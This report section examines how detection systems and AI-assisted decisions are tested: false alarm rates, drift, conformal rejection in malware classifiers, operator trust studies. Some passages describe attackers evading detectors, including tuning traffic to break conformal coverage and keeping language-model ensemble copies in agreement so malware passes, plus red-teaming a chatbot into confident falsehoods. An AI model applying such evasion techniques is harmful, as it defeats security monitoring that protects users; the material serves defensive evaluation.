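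In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) looked for paired detection and false alarm rates in 21 articles on intrusion detectors that use real or simulated quantum computing. They recovered 24 pairs, from only five of the articles. Ten pairs described performance on training data, and four came from a study whose researchers had adjusted their method after looking at the test results. Another four were reported as percentages without the number of cases. The remaining six were usable, but nobody could confirm that the test data had been independent. The team could not obtain the full text of six articles, which may contain some of the missing rates.

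In the best-documented comparison, a quantum method had a false alarm rate of 3.3%, against 6.9% for a conventional one, and both detected about 94% of attacks. The test set contained 11,332 attacks and 9,251 harmless cases, so about 97% of the quantum method's alarms were real. If only one case in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 0.3% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues warn against assuming that benchmark rates will hold on working networks, where they may well be worse.

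### Tests of security products

Commercial testers began counting false alarms before many researchers did. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests antivirus products against current malware and separately against large collections of clean files, and it lowers the award of any product that blocks too many clean files. In its test of protection against malicious websites, a product that asks the user what to do gets half credit if the wrong choice would let the malware through. This is a crude and generous way to score abstention, because a product that asked about everything would get 50% without detecting anything.

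MITRE, a US nonprofit, imitates the methods of known hacking groups step by step and records which steps each security product detects. It doesn't rank the products. In 2024 it added harmless activity to the test and began reporting false positives and the number of alerts, which made it harder for a product to look good by flagging everything.

Neither organisation tests the confidence that products attach to their alerts. Security products often label alerts as low, medium, high or critical, but these labels mostly describe how serious the threat would be if it were real. A laboratory could record the label on every alert and publish the share of "critical" alerts that were real. Because the test's mix of attacks and harmless activity is artificial, the laboratory would also have to publish the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each label, so that customers could adjust the odds that an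 alert is real to suit their own networks.

### Screening for weapons

Guns and knives are rare at entrances, and a false alarm leads to a search or worse. Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from keys and phones. New York City's police tried them in the subway in the summer of 2024. The Associated Press reported that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, 12 knife detections and no gun detections. If every knife counts as a threat, about 9% of the alarms were real, but police did not say whether the knives were illegal. Nobody searched the people who set off no alarm, so the trial couldn't measure how many weapons the scanners missed.

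A controlled test can measure misses because the tester knows who is carrying what. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, sent people through an Evolv scanner with various weapons. According to BBC News, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about a quarter and nearly two-thirds. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

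Other systems look for guns in video from ordinary security cameras. On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know that and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed the student, Taki Allen, and found that the supposed gun was an empty crisp packet. Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but maintained that its process had worked as intended, because the software had passed the image to people to check.

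A threshold that makes sense when a false alarm takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time may be far too low when one can bring armed police to a child. A district with 5,000 cameras would get nearly ten false alerts a week even if each camera produced only one every ten years, while years may pass without a real gun in view. There seems to be no public, independent table of detection and false alarm rates for these camera systems like the one NIST keeps for face recognition. A school that wants to know how often an alert will be real has to rely on the seller's figures or collect its own.

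## Testing in operation, when data and attackers change

A test result describes one version of a system on one set of cases. Once the system is in use, the cases change, the vendor may replace the model, and attackers look for ways past it. A detector can get much worse without its users noticing, because it raises no alarm when it misses a threat.

### Why a good score decays

| What changes | Example | Does calibration survive? |
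|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A rare type of file becomes common | Only if confidence was right for each type |
| Base rate | Attacks become ten times rarer | No, but a correction to the odds repairs it |
| Meaning of a label | A company starts counting adware as malware | No, and repair needs new labels |
| The model | The vendor releases an update | Unknown until someone tests the new version |
| The attacker | Criminals rewrite malware until it passes | No, and any repair may be temporary |

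Like System A in the opening example, a malware detector that attaches the same confidence to every verdict becomes overconfident when hard cases become more common. For malware detectors, packed files are often the hard cases. (Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which hides its contents from a scanner.)

A change in what a label means is harder to notice. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 files a score of 5%, and 50 of them are malware and another 200 are adware. If the company decides that adware counts as malware, the right score for the group becomes 25%, although neither the files nor the detector has changed.

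After a vendor updates a model, the past results on record come from a different model. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 was much better calibrated than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A correction fitted to the older model could easily have made the newer one underconfident.

Unlike ordinary drift, which affects a detector's strong and weak points alike, attackers respond to the detector. They search for its weak points and send more of whatever gets past it.

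### Training on the future

Malware researchers long missed this decay because they split their data at random. Suppose a new family of malware appears in October and a researcher has 100 samples of it. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in the training data and 20 in the test data, where the classifier recognises them easily because it was trained on near-copies. In real use, the first samples arrive before anyone has labelled any of that family.

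In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues retested three classifiers of Android malware on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period. They required every training app to be older than every test app. They also took the harmless and malicious test apps from the same months, because a classifier can otherwise score well by telling old apps from new ones. Malware made up about 10% of the test apps, a realistic share. Published results for such classifiers had reached 0.99 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. The classifiers did much worse under the new rules, and they tended to deteriorate as the test apps got newer.

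Pendlebury's group reported performance month by month as well as in a single summary. A buyer needs the monthly figures to estimate how soon the detector will need retraining.

### Rejecting unfamiliar files

One response to decay is to withhold verdicts on files unlike those the classifier learned from. Roberto Jordaney and colleagues proposed this in 2017 in a system called Transcend, which borrows the strangeness scores of conformal prediction. When the classifier calls a new file malware, Transcend compares the file's strangeness with that of known malware:

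p-value = known files of the predicted class at least as strange as the new one ÷ all known files of that class

If 12 of 1,000 known malware files are at least as strange as the new file, its p-value is 0.012. This is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the system rejects the malware verdict and sends the file to an analyst.

Transcend's original calculation was slow because it scored each training file against all the others. Federico Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues developed faster versions in Transcendent, published in 2022. One version scores new files against a held-out set, as in ordinary conformal prediction. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on accepted verdicts while rejecting no more than a set share, such as 15%.

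If new malware resembled the old, a cut-off of 0.05 would reject about 5% of it, and an analyst would have to check those files needlessly. The cut-off sets no limit on how many unfamiliar files will be accepted with wrong verdicts, so researchers have to measure that by experiment.

### Packed Windows files

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) trained a malware classifier on Windows files from 2017 and 2018, combining ten neural networks with a set of decision trees. It was 99.5% accurate on held-out files from the same source. On files from 2019 and 2020, accuracy fell only slightly, to 99.2%, but the false alarm rate more than doubled, from 0.5% to 1.2%.

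The classifier's accuracy fell to about 72% on a collection in which most files were packed. It labelled 84% of the harmless files as malware, and these false alarms made up nearly all its errors. It had probably learned to treat signs of packing as signs of malware, but honest developers also pack software to protect it from copying.

The researchers then compared two ways of rejecting verdicts. The earlier method, from Transcendent, uses the classifier's probability to measure how strange a sample is. Their own method uses the average uncertainty of the ten networks, which is highest when the networks put the probability of malware at 50%.

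| Packed files | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 111,811 | 76,826 |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 112,022 | 147,007 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 20,037 | 14,157 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 67,844 | 73,724 |
| Share of accepted verdicts that were wrong | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Yumlembam and colleagues emphasise that their method accepted 16% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 23% for the earlier method, a reduction of about 30%. But it did this by accepting 40,865 fewer verdicts overall, both correct and wrong, and only 5,880 of those were wrong. Rejecting the same number of the earlier method's accepted verdicts at random would have removed about 6,200 wrong ones.

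The new method also did worse on the most dangerous error, accepting malware as harmless. The classifier mistook 2,000 malware files for harmless ones, and the new method accepted 142 of those verdicts, while the earlier method accepted 39. Both methods did better than accepting every verdict, which would have left 28% of verdicts wrong. But two-thirds of the files were malware. Among the harmless files alone, roughly seven in ten accepted verdicts were wrong under either method, so neither method would be much use to a company whose packed files are mostly harmless.

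The study split its training collection at random because some of the data lacked precise dates. The researchers treat the tests on separate collections as a partial substitute for time-ordered testing. This is reasonable for the files from 2019 and 2020, but the packed files mostly date from the same period as the training data, so testing on them measures the effect of a change in file type rather than the effect of time.

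### Random changes and deliberate ones

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested the coverage guarantee itself. Li fine-tuned small language models to sort network connections into five classes, such as normal traffic and types of attack, and used conformal prediction to return sets of classes meant to contain the right one 95% of the time. Li then randomly altered details that an attacker can control, such as the number of packets sent. These are the results for one model on three datasets, with two sizes of alteration.

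| Dataset | Coverage, threshold from clean traffic | Coverage, threshold from altered traffic | Classes in the average set, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84–85% | 95% | About 1 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 36–39% | 95–97% | 4.2–4.5 of 5 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 8–9% | 94–97% | Several |

Recalibrating on similarly altered traffic restored the guarantee, as expected from the theory, because the held-out and new connections were exchangeable again. On CIC-IDS-2018, however, meeting the guarantee required returning nearly every class, which gives an analyst almost no information. The alterations had damaged the model's ability to rank the classes, and changing the threshold cannot repair that.

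A common shortcut for handling changed inputs is to keep the clean data and give more weight to cases that resemble the new ones. It worked poorly here, making no difference on CIC-IDS-2018 and giving coverage of 16%, 73% and 64% in three runs on RT-IoT2022 with the larger alterations. When old and new inputs hardly overlap, a few old cases receive almost all the weight.

A deliberate attacker breaks the guarantee even after recalibration on altered traffic. The guarantee covers one random alteration per connection, but an attacker can try several and keep the most damaging. If each try had an independent 5% chance of pushing the right class out of the set, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 64% of the time. In Li's experiment, the attacker tried 20 alterations and kept the one that most lowered the model's score for the true class, which reduced coverage to about 87% for one model and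 76–79% for another. Coverage fell less than it would have if the tries were independent, presumably because different alterations of one connection tend to have similar effects.

This attacker could see the model's scores, which few real attackers can. When the attacker used a stand-in model to choose alterations, coverage stayed near 95%. An operator can therefore make attacks harder by keeping scores private, although an attacker who can buy the same product can test it independently.

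Li also proposes the stricter defence of using only traffic features that the attacker can't affect. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attempted attacks changed the restricted models' inputs, so their coverage stayed exactly the same. When models used all the features, the attacks cut coverage to less than 1%. The restriction lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

The defence depends on correctly listing the details an attacker can't change. Li's list includes how long a connection lasts and how much data the other side returns, but a real attacker can often influence both by making different requests. The experiments also altered rows in a table of traffic statistics, and Li doesn't claim that real packets could produce every altered row.

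An attacker may also target the uncertainty measure. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) describes a malware detector that runs the same file through several copies of a language model and withholds a verdict if they disagree. If five of ten copies label the file malicious and five label it harmless, an analyst looks at it. Karbab assumes that an attacker who knows this will try to keep the malware working, weaken the evidence against it and keep the copies in agreement. If the attacker succeeds at all three, every copy confidently labels the file harmless. Testing with only strange or noisy files can't show how often that would happen.

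### The blind spot in reviewing alerts

Security teams already investigate alerts, so alerts are the easiest source of labels for a tester. But they contain no information about missed threats. Suppose a detector examines a million files a month, and by June attackers have found a way to disguise some malware.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 200 | 400 |
| Caught | 180 | 180 |
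| Missed | 20 | 220 |
| False alarms | 820 | 820 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 18% | 18% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 45% |

A team that reviews every alert sees 1,000 alerts each month, of which 180 are real. The team cannot tell from its records that the detection rate has halved.

Testers can address this by labeling a random sample of the files that raised no alert, but when threats are rare they have to label a great many. In June, 220 of the 999,000 unflagged files are malicious. A random sample of 1,000 has an 80% chance of containing none of them, and finding none in a sample that size would not rule out about 3,000 missed threats.

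Testers can find more misses by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 unflagged files scored just below the threshold, and 150 of the 220 misses are among them. Checking 1,000 of those files would find about 15 misses, each representing ten, which gives an estimate of 150. The other 70 are scattered among 989,000 files that the detector scored as clearly harmless, and even a large sample of those files will probably not include them. A skilled attacker aims for this second kind of miss, so testers also need a method that doesn't depend on the detector's scores.

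One such method is to plant known test cases. If a tester adds 50 malicious files to the month's traffic and the detector catches 45, its detection rate on files like those is 90%, give or take about eight percentage points. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Planted cases are already labeled, so the tester gets results the same day. But they test only for attacks the tester thought of, and samples the vendor has already seen will make the product look better than it is.

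### Delayed labels and changing inputs

Genuine cases take longer to label. An analyst may need weeks to establish that an unfamiliar file is malicious, and the cases labelled quickly tend to be easy. If 60 of a month's 100 malicious files are confirmed within a week and the detector caught 57 of them, its detection rate looks like 95%. If the other 40 take three months to confirm and it caught only 20 of them, the true rate was 77%. A tester who always scores the latest labels will keep overestimating the detection rate. It is better to store each verdict and its confidence when the system produces them, wait a fixed period, and then score the whole month at once.

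Input tracking gives an earlier warning because it needs no labels. The tester compares this month's inputs with those in the original test, for instance by file type, size or share of rejected verdicts. In the Windows study, the new method rejected 19% of verdicts on familiar files and 71% on packed ones, a clear sign of trouble. But it also rejected 35% on files from 2019 and 2020, when the classifier was still 99.2% accurate. A shift in inputs is therefore a reason to collect labels, but doesn't by itself show that accuracy has fallen. Input tracking would also miss a change like the one in the adware example, in which the inputs stayed the same.

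Monthly retesting can help show whether a score changed because of the model or because of the cases. Each month, the tester runs a fixed set of cases and a fresh set. If the score on the fixed set changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the vendor has probably changed the model or its settings. If that score holds steady and the score on the fresh set drops, the cases have changed. The fixed set must stay secret, or the vendor may train on it.

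With enough recent labels, the operator can recalibrate the detector. The labels need weights because testers check alerts far more often than other files. If they label 500 of 1,000 alerts and 1,000 of 999,000 unflagged files, each labelled alert represents two files and each labelled unflagged file represents 999. Recalibrating without these weights would overestimate how common threats are by a factor of hundreds. If the detector no longer separates threats from harmless files, the operator needs to retrain or replace it.

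An outside evaluator can do most of this, but only with the operator's cooperation. The evaluator needs scores for unflagged cases as well as for alerts, and can't get them if the product logs only alerts.

### What NIST has tried and proposed

NIST's ARIA pilot came closer to real use than most benchmarks do. It tested a meal planner, a television guide and a travel guide with fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. Red teamers tried to make the travel guide state falsehoods confidently, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned their own trips and filled in a questionnaire. NIST reports that seven annotators then judged 508 conversations from the tests.

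In field testing, NIST scored what annotators found separately from what users reported. Higher scores again mean more risk.

| Field testing | Annotators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 |
| Television guide | 3.58 | 5.00 |

Users perceived less risk than annotators did in two of the three applications. These are example scores from a small pilot, but they are a reason not to substitute customer complaints for expert labels. Experts also had difficulty. When judging whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 15% of the cases where the question applied in one set of judgements.

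In all three examples, an application's overall score equals the highest of its three test scores. This is cautious, but it means the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from eight fixed prompts. The field testers behaved like ordinary users, but they were following instructions in a test environment. ARIA did not track a product over months of service, so it couldn't measure drift.

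NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) takes an organisation through four stages, starting with its own objectives, to produce an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools". These generate data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST includes a worked example and says the framework should suit anything from a simple statistical model to an agent. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, considers the framework a useful change for managers who rely on checklists. However, if two organisations design their own assessments, their results may not be comparable. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

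### How much testing in operation takes place

There seem to be no public figures on how many deployed AI systems are tested in use, or how many are tested by outsiders. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI after deployment, NIST (2026) describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". It lists confirming that a system works reliably in real conditions and tracking drift among the purposes of monitoring. The playbook for NIST's risk framework suggests that organisations regularly track a system's risks and benefits after release, but it is voluntary and leaves the work to the organisation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market, which is not independent testing either.

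Outsiders retest some products. AV-Comparatives keeps testing antivirus software against current malware, and NIST adds new face recognition algorithms to its tables as developers submit them. These tests can show whether a product is keeping up with new threats or improving from one version to the next. But testers run them in laboratories on cases they chose, so the tests can't measure how often a particular hospital's or bank's system is wrong now. To find that out, the public mostly depends on operators and vendors checking their own systems, and on news reports of serious incidents.

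## Whether operators trust a system the right amount

Even a well-tested system can do harm if its operator ignores its correct warnings or accepts its mistakes. Calibrated trust is therefore distinct from the system's calibrated confidence. It means that the operator relies on the system as much as its abilities justify, neither more nor less.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated even when an operator trusts it too much or too little, and an operator can trust a badly calibrated system the right amount. Suppose a threat detector marks each alert as 2% or 90% likely to be real, and both figures are accurate. Threats are rare, so nearly all the alerts are marked 2%. After weeks of false alarms, an analyst trusts the detector too little and starts closing every alert unread, including those marked 90%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) lists the number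 of alerts, their erratic quality and their lack of context as causes of such fatigue in security teams. By contrast, an operator who has learned that a scanner's "99%" means about 70%, and checks its findings accordingly, trusts the scanner the right amount even though it is badly calibrated.

People can also trust a system too much. A chatbot may give a fluent summary of a contract with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, and the reader may sign anyway. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes an experiment in which people labelled news articles, first alone and then with an AI's help. When the AI was completely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence tended to rise whether the AI was right or wrong.

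### Asking people and watching them

Researchers have proposed more than 60 measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, according to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers. Many are questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes work by McGrath and colleagues, who checked that the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale still works for current AI and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

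A trust score alone doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. A score of six out of seven may be right for one system and far too high for another. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports security analysts' scores on a trust questionnaire, rescaled to 0–100, as "trust calibration", although such scores measure only how much the analysts trust the system.

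Behaviour gives more direct evidence. Suppose an AI advises three operators on the same 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Accepts selectively | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 |

The last two operators both accept 80 pieces of advice, which matches the AI's accuracy, but only one can tell good advice from bad. A tester therefore needs both of the middle columns. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with AI help, reports both kinds of error. People missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7%.

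A person who agrees with the AI isn't always relying on it, because they might have given the same answer alone. Testers can ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then count how often they switch. But committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance, so this test may make people look more careful than they are at work. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing people who get advice with a separate group who don't, but then they can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

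Questionnaire answers about trust can differ from behaviour because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily, partly because social barriers made human experts harder to approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may have to use a system they don't trust much. Answers and behaviour can also differ because a questionnaire usually records a general impression, while reliance varies from case to case.

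### Does showing confidence help?

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person made 40 judgements and learned the right answer after each one. The AI got 32 of the 40 right, and its confidence was misleadingly high for four of its eight errors.

| What people saw | Average accuracy |
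|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Showing people the AI's confidence appears to have helped, though the gain over copying the AI was only one decision in 40. The researchers tested significance against a separately recruited group with no AI. The group that saw only the AI's answer is a fairer comparison, because the software assigned people at random to the four AI groups. The difference between that group and the people who saw confidence was 3.5 percentage points, or about two standard errors, so the evidence is borderline. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw confidence were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and unsure, but more likely to when it was wrong and overconfident.

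A larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind found no such benefit. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, received different kinds of help or none. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People shown the AI's judgement and confidence did not do significantly better overall, and they did significantly worse than people working alone on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%.

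The two results are compatible. Behzad's participants saw a mix of high and low confidence, which could help them decide when to follow the AI. The DeepMind analysis included only cases where confidence was already low, so the confidence score could do little to distinguish good advice from bad. Confidence also helps less when people and the AI struggle with the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly followed high-confidence advice more often, but their decisions didn't improve because they couldn't solve the low-confidence cases either.

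Jain and colleagues got more from the AI's confidence by using it to decide which sentences people should check. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Sending the low-confidence ones to people and taking the majority answer raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people saw the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates these results a little. As the fact-checkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the full display, with reasoning, judgement and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

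Dividing the work between people and AI helped much less in a later test on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined answers from people and GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception, among other subjects. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of about four questions in 952. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those questions. Better discrimination would therefore have helped, but it could have raised the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points.

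### Learning what the numbers mean

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour of dot. The colours were evenly split, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence wasn't shifted. But when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

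These were favourable conditions for learning. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal judge would have scored 97%, and feedback was immediate, which is rare for security analysts.

A well-calibrated AI doesn't necessarily make people better calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed immature cells, which can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, others saw more cautious ones that understated the AI's accuracy, and others saw only its yes-or-no answers. They were then tested without the AI. Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, with the calibration term of their Brier score falling from 0.063 to 0.041.

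The novices were about 70% accurate at the start but gave extreme probabilities almost half the time. Near-certainty was appropriate for the AI, which was right 94% of the time, but it was a bad example for the novices to follow. Their accuracy rose by three or four points in the cautious group and by similar amounts in the others, so the novices mainly learned from the cautious display to give less extreme probabilities. Learning this could harm people who are already too hesitant.

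An operator's own calibration may affect how much AI advice helps. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists were only 0.52 percentage points more accurate on average with AI. The gains were larger for initially less accurate radiologists and for those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy.

### Trust in military systems

Military testers studied over-trust long before current language models existed. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had time to see that the targets weren't missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it. Patriot's record against missiles was poor evidence that it could recognise friendly aircraft.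 Pre-war tests had used tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, while friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in the war.

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the US defence department launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Potomac Officers Club's *Department of Defense to Launch Pilot Center for Evaluating AI Trustworthiness* put the center's initial funding at about $20 million. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust. CaTE planned to develop such standards through case studies that put people and AI together in live exercises and simulations.

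An army laboratory has studied soldiers' trust in AI weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe collecting trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat, simulations and engineering events. They wrote a survey about AI weapons and recorded soldiers using real systems in a live exercise. They then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. A virtual version lets researchers repeat a situation exactly, including a system error that would be too dangerous to stage with real weapons.

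CaTE published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust, according to the summary in *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The centre's latest publication appears to be *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, August 2025), which advises developers on preparing data. There seems to be no later public statement about whether the centre is still active.

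In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) also announced general frameworks for testing models, their integration with other systems, their use in operations, and human-systems integration, meaning how well people and the system work together. CDAO describes the human-systems framework as a guide to what a test strategy should consider. It said the frameworks were aimed at "building trust", which is a poor goal if the system doesn't deserve more trust. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, instead lists calibrated trust as something to test, along with human-systems integration and human-machine teaming.

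### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, proposes a way to tell users how much is known about a system. The system is scored from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions. The scores apply to one task, and a system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. The paper's two examples are ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who monitors non-proliferation agreements, and PhaseNet, which picks out earthquake waves in Italian seismic data.

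| Dimension | What it covers | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well performance is known | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | Measurement of systematic errors and of the effects of changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Whether users can understand and predict outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse and attack | 2 | 1 |
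| Usability | Interface, training and documentation | 3 | 1 |

A high performance score means that testers know how well the system works, even if it works badly. PhaseNet scored 3 because researchers had measured its performance on the target data and estimated the uncertainty. It finds about 80% of the waves, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT had good results on general science tests but none on nuclear science, and it gave users no measure of uncertainty.

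The model could stop a buyer from mistaking a famous product for a well-tested one, but the evidence for some scores is weak. The evidence listed for ChatGPT's score of 2 on bias and robustness includes its place in a public ranking based on users' preferred answers, which doesn't directly measure bias or robustness. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective. They want an expert who knows the system to do the scoring, and that expert could be its developer.

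Despite its name, the model doesn't measure anyone's trust at the lower levels. Only level 4 of performance characterisation requires testers to measure how well people do their task with the system, and the researchers consider level 4 aspirational for most systems. Neither of their two examples tests whether users who see the scores rely on a system more appropriately.

### Raising the score without improving the system

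A developer can raise trust scores by changing what users see. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of an AI's outlines of disease on spinal scans. Displaying the AI's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. They also rated the outlines as better. These figures don't measure whether the physicians caught more of the AI's mistakes, and the shorter reviews could mean they caught fewer.

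Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and that the appearance of transparency alone can raise it. This is a strong reason not to accept a trust score as evidence that a product is good. But more trust can be an improvement even if the system stays the same, because some people trust too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. With explanations, they were right 48.8% of the time. If the AI did as well as usual on these questions, people would have been right much more often by following it more.

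To test whether a new display builds useful trust or only persuades people, an evaluator can give them a mix of correct and deliberately wrong advice, with and without the display. A good display raises acceptance of the correct advice without raising acceptance of the wrong advice. If both rise equally, the display has made people more compliant but no better at judging the system.
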